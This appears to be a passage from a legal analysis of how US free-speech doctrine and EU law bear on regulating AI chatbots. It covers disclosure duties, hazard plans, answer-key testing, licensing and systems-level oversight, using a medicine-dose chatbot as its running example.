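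The Ninth Circuit decided *X Corp. v. Bonta* a few weeks later. California had required social media companies to report how they moderated categories of content chosen by the state, including hate speech and misinformation. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the trial court had allowed the law under *Zauderer*. The appeals court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reports, but suggested that a state could make companies publish their terms of service and existing moderation policies. A state could therefore probably make an AI developer publish its existing policy on medical answers, but requiring the developer to explain how it handles "misinformation" would be much riskier legally.

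On November 9, 2026, the same court issued a mixed ruling on two California climate laws. Companies must report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court treated these reports as commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and let the requirement go ahead because the reports inform investors and help reduce emissions.

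The court applied strict scrutiny to the other two duties and found both likely unconstitutional. One covered "Scope 3" emissions, which come from suppliers, customers and others outside the company. Companies would have had to collect those figures from third parties or estimate them from industry averages, and the court thought neither method accurate enough to justify the burden. The other duty required a report on climate-related financial risks, in which a company would have to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and say how climate change should affect its business. The court regarded this as a value-laden judgment on a contested subject.

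The ruling covers only whether to block the laws while the case continues. According to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026), either side can still ask the full court to rehear the appeal. The trial court must also decide whether the Scope 3 duty can be separated from the rest of its law. If it can't, California will probably also lose the emissions reports that the court approved. A legislature that combines factual and subjective duties in one statute could therefore lose both.

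The court's demand for evidence may matter most for AI. The duty to report Scope 3 emissions failed partly because California had no evidence that such reports reduce emissions. A state defending hazard plans for chatbots under strict scrutiny would also have to show that the plans reduce false claims, and no government has that evidence yet.

The Scope 3 ruling could also help a firm that builds on someone else's model. If a law required the dose firm to report how its supplier trained the model, the firm could object that the law made it speak about another company's conduct using figures it couldn't check. The objection is weaker here than it was for Scope 3, because the model is part of the product the firm sells. Requiring the firm to test the finished chatbot instead would avoid the objection.

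### xAI's challenge to the data summaries

AB 2013, the California law that requires public summaries of training data, is the main test of these principles for AI. In January 2026, xAI (now SpaceXAI) asked a federal court to block it. The company called the law content- and viewpoint-based and said it would expose trade secrets (Law360, *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). In *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) considered part of the free-speech argument weak because the law doesn't require developers to report on bias.

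Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4. He treated the summary as a disclosure to the public, not a report to the government, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Under the Oregon drug-price ruling, a public disclosure gets strict scrutiny unless it is commercial speech. Bernal found that the summary probably is commercial speech, and the Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces his reasons. He reasoned that the summaries help people choose between products, and he saw nothing political in a consumer wanting to know whether a developer had trained a model on certain medical data. He rejected the argument that California was trying to change the models' viewpoints because nothing in the law's wording suggested it.

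Bernal then chose the Central Hudson test over the more lenient Zauderer test, because the Supreme Court has mostly used Zauderer for misleading advertising. xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win, but he wrote that it had a "distinct possibility" of winning once both sides had produced evidence. That evidence might show, for example, that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers. The summaries that OpenAI has published for the EU are vague, which suggests that xAI could find such evidence.

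xAI appealed. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the state's description of the summaries as "classic commercial speech". The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28. The trial is on hold, and developers still have to publish their summaries.

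The climate ruling, issued nine days before the hearing, seems to favour California on most of the law's twelve items. The dates on which a developer collected its data are much like a record of its past emissions. A few items, such as explaining how the datasets serve the system's purpose, require more judgment.

The Supreme Court could change the test before any of this is settled. The drug industry has asked it to review the Oregon ruling, in a case now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*, and in June the justices asked for the federal government's views. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, puts the usual chance of review after such a request at 70% to 75%. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which opposes the Oregon law.

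### Publishing facts

Judging by the decisions so far, a duty to publish facts about a product is the kind of process rule most likely to survive a free-expression challenge. For the dose chatbot, those facts could include the model's version, the date of each leaflet, the number of complaints and the results of a named test.

The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which presents the free-speech organisation's brief in the appeal, makes the best case for disclosure duties. The Institute argues that large companies control nearly all the information about how their AI systems work, and that accurate facts about a product help people make decisions as consumers and citizens. It concludes that disclosure serves the purpose of the First Amendment, so courts should review disclosure laws leniently.

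The strongest reply is that such a power may have no natural limit, because consumers might like to know almost anything about a company, including facts that would help its competitors. In a Supreme Court brief in the Oregon case, xAI (2026) argued that the Ninth Circuit has stretched "commercial" speech too far and that its approach has no limiting principle. Forrest's question at the November hearing suggests at least one judge on the panel takes this concern seriously.

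The dose chatbot is an easier case, because its customers are paying for accuracy. But unlike measuring a tonne of carbon dioxide, measuring a false-claim rate requires somebody to decide which claims are false. A law can avoid most of this difficulty by requiring the firm to name its reference, as in "1.2% of tested doses disagreed with the US label". If the state instead required the developer of a general assistant to publish the assistant's rate of "false" answers about immigration, the developer would have to adopt somebody's view of a contested subject, much as in *X Corp*.

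### Writing opinions about harm

Hazard plans are harder to defend than factual disclosures, because the firm has to judge what could go wrong and how much it matters. In *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*, Goldman draws the broadest conclusion from *NetChoice*. He thinks all mandated risk assessments for companies that publish content may be open to the same challenge, because they involve opinions about that content, and he calls AI risk assessments censorship. A chatbot's wrong dose fits this argument in one respect, because it hurts people only if they read and believe it, and the firm can reduce the risk only by changing what the chatbot writes.

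But the hazard in the dose firm's plan is liver damage, and no one thinks the state is using overdoses as a pretext for suppressing an idea. The Ninth Circuit left room for requiring reports on some kinds of risk. A law would have a fair chance of being upheld if it covered products sold for medical advice, named specific injuries and referred to existing labels. A law requiring every developer to assess "risks from misinformation" would compel the kind of opinions that the court protected in *NetChoice*.

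SB 53, California's law on frontier models, is in between. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and describe how they assess catastrophic risks. A developer could compare this with the climate-risk reports, since both involve predictions about events that may never happen. The state could answer that SB 53 concerns the developer's own product, and that how to prevent a cyberattack is less political than how climate change should affect a business.

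The same rulings may push legislators to prescribe methods, although Coglianese and Crum think regulators know too little about AI to do so. In the climate case, the court said that California could have regulated emissions directly. Applied to chatbots, that reasoning would favour an order to install a calculator that enforces the label's limits over an order to think about hazards and write a plan. Legislators could still lose in court if judges decide that the chatbot's answers are protected, because the calculator would block some of those answers.

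### Following an official answer key

If the state writes the answer key for a release test, a firm can break the law because its model disagrees with the state.

False statements don't automatically lose First Amendment protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving a military medal. The government can still punish falsehoods that do particular kinds of harm, as fraud and libel do. A general duty to make true statements would therefore be very hard to defend, whether the law applied it to each of a model's answers or to a sample of answers in a release test.

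*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) is a difficult precedent for regulating claims about medicine doses. Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting a mushroom encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that they couldn't sue the publisher under product-liability law and that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. But the court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It suggested that software that fails to work as designed might also be a product.

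The dose chatbot looks more like a chart, since people get a number from it and act on it. A general assistant looks more like the encyclopedia when it discusses the history of paracetamol, but more like a chart when someone asks it how many tablets to take. A state that wanted to test the chatbot's doses could also point out that it already approves the text of drug labels, so it wouldn't need a new office to decide what is true.

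There are good objections even to testing a chatbot's answers against drug labels. Labels change, countries set different limits, and doctors may lawfully prescribe more than a label recommends. A chatbot that told a user about new research could fail the test because the label didn't yet reflect it. One solution is to test whether the chatbot correctly reports what the label says. People can check whether the label's limit is 3,000 mg a day even if they think that limit is too low, and the chatbot would be free to add the new research.

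This solution doesn't work for history or politics, where no equivalent of the label exists. A government can test for political values instead, as China's standard does with "socialist core values". The US procurement rule on "truth-seeking" models is easier to defend in court than a general law would be, because the government has more freedom to choose what it buys than to tell private buyers what they may use. US law on credit ratings avoids the issue by barring the regulator from controlling the substance of the ratings.

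### Waiting for permission

American courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which stop someone from speaking until an official approves. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, even though the government claimed publication would damage national security. If a language model is a means of producing speech, a licensing law such as the proposed MONITOR Act looks like a law requiring a licence for a printing press. It would also delay every answer the model could give, including the harmless ones.

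Supporters of licensing can reply that people use these models to carry out tasks as well as to read what they produce. The US already requires approval for many medical devices, including some software, and a model that can carry out a cyberattack does more than express ideas. A licence that depended on tests for such abilities would be much more likely to be lawful than one that depended on the accuracy of a model's statements. A licence for the dose chatbot would have the best chance of being lawful if the chatbot were regulated as a medical device.

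Film law suggests how to make a licensing scheme safer. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's film-licensing system and held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and bear the burden of proof there. These safeguards protect speech by making the government bear the consequences of delay. Applied to AI, they would bring back the weakness of the CAISI proposal, since an understaffed agency would have to let untested models through.

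### Europe weighs speech against other interests

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information, but allows restrictions for listed reasons, including protecting public health and other people's reputations. A restriction must have a basis in law, pursue one of those aims and be "necessary in a democratic society", which requires it to be proportionate. European judges can therefore weigh how much a hazard plan restricts speech against how much good it does, without first deciding whether the plan is commercial speech. A plan to prevent overdoses should easily meet this test.

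Article 10 allows states to license broadcasters and cinemas, though the European Court of Human Rights examines prior restraints with particular care. In *Hertel v. Switzerland* (1998), the court ruled for a researcher whom Swiss courts had forbidden to say that food from microwave ovens was dangerous. His minority opinion was possibly worthless, but the court thought it unreasonable to limit debate to generally accepted ideas on subjects where certainty is unlikely. An answer key that penalised every departure from the scientific consensus could face the same objection.

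The EU's Digital Services Act is the largest attempt to regulate how companies manage speech. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess each year the "systemic risks" that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services. These include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, civic discourse and public health. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and proportionate measures against those risks. Independent auditors check compliance, and the European Commission can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

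A false statement about paracetamol may be legal on a platform covered by these rules, but the company must still consider whether its systems spread such statements widely enough to harm public health. It could respond by changing its recommendations or linking to the medicine's label, without an official having to order it to delete anything. The Act also protects speech directly. Freedom of expression is one of the fundamental rights in the assessment, so the company must also assess the risk of removing too much.

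An American version of the Digital Services Act's duty to reduce "negative effects on civic discourse" would probably fail in court. That phrase is at least as open to interpretation as the "potentially harmful" content in *NetChoice*, and the duty would presumably get strict scrutiny. Goldman doubts that the Act can be carried over to the US for this reason. In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, over misleading blue checkmarks, the advertising archive and researchers' access to data, none of which required it to judge effects on civic discourse.

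### Regulating the system or the single decision

*Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek 2022) makes the most influential argument for this kind of regulation. Large platforms make millions of moderation decisions a day, and mistakes are inevitable. Better treatment of the few users who appeal does little for everyone else. The important decisions come earlier, when a company chooses its software, its staffing and which kind of error it would rather make. Lawmakers and critics, however, tend to picture content moderation as a series of court cases, in which a platform rules on one post and the user appeals.

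Douek therefore wants regulators to look at the company's decision-making as a whole. They could require it to separate the people who enforce its rules from those who handle growth or lobbying, keep records, and study its errors in bulk. This approach suits chatbots even better than platforms, because a developer can't hold a hearing on each answer, and correcting one wrong dose doesn't protect the next person who asks. A regulator could instead check whether the sales team can overrule a pharmacist who wants to stop a release.

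The usual reply is that a company facing a vague duty and a large fine will remove anything that might cause trouble. Suppose a firm earns 1 cent for each answer about medicines, and 1% of those answers are false. If it expects to pay an average of 50 cents for each false answer, the expected penalty is half a cent per answer, so it keeps answering. If the duty is so unclear that the firm assumes a penalty of $2 instead, the expected penalty is 2 cents per answer, and it stops answering questions about medicines. Users then lose 99 right answers for every false one the firm avoids. Under California's children's code, a negligent violation could cost $2,500 per affected child, or $2.5 billion for a service with a million affected children.

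Goldman expects companies to censor themselves aggressively in response to such duties, and they have an incentive to do so even if nobody in government asks them to remove a particular statement. The regulator can also influence speech informally by hinting that next year's risk report should show more progress on some topic. This pressure is harder to challenge than an order to delete a post, because there may be no order to take to court.

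But the reply applies much more to open-ended duties to reduce harm than to the organizational duties that Douek emphasizes. The dose firm can keep a source log, or let its pharmacist stop a release, without predicting what an official will consider harmful. Even those duties would be intrusive at a newspaper, so whether US courts uphold them may depend on how far judges accept that building a model is like editing a newspaper. If a duty to reduce errors came with a limit on wrongful refusals, the limit would remove much of the incentive to stop answering. Courts might strike down that limit for a general assistant, because the state would be compelling the assistant to speak.
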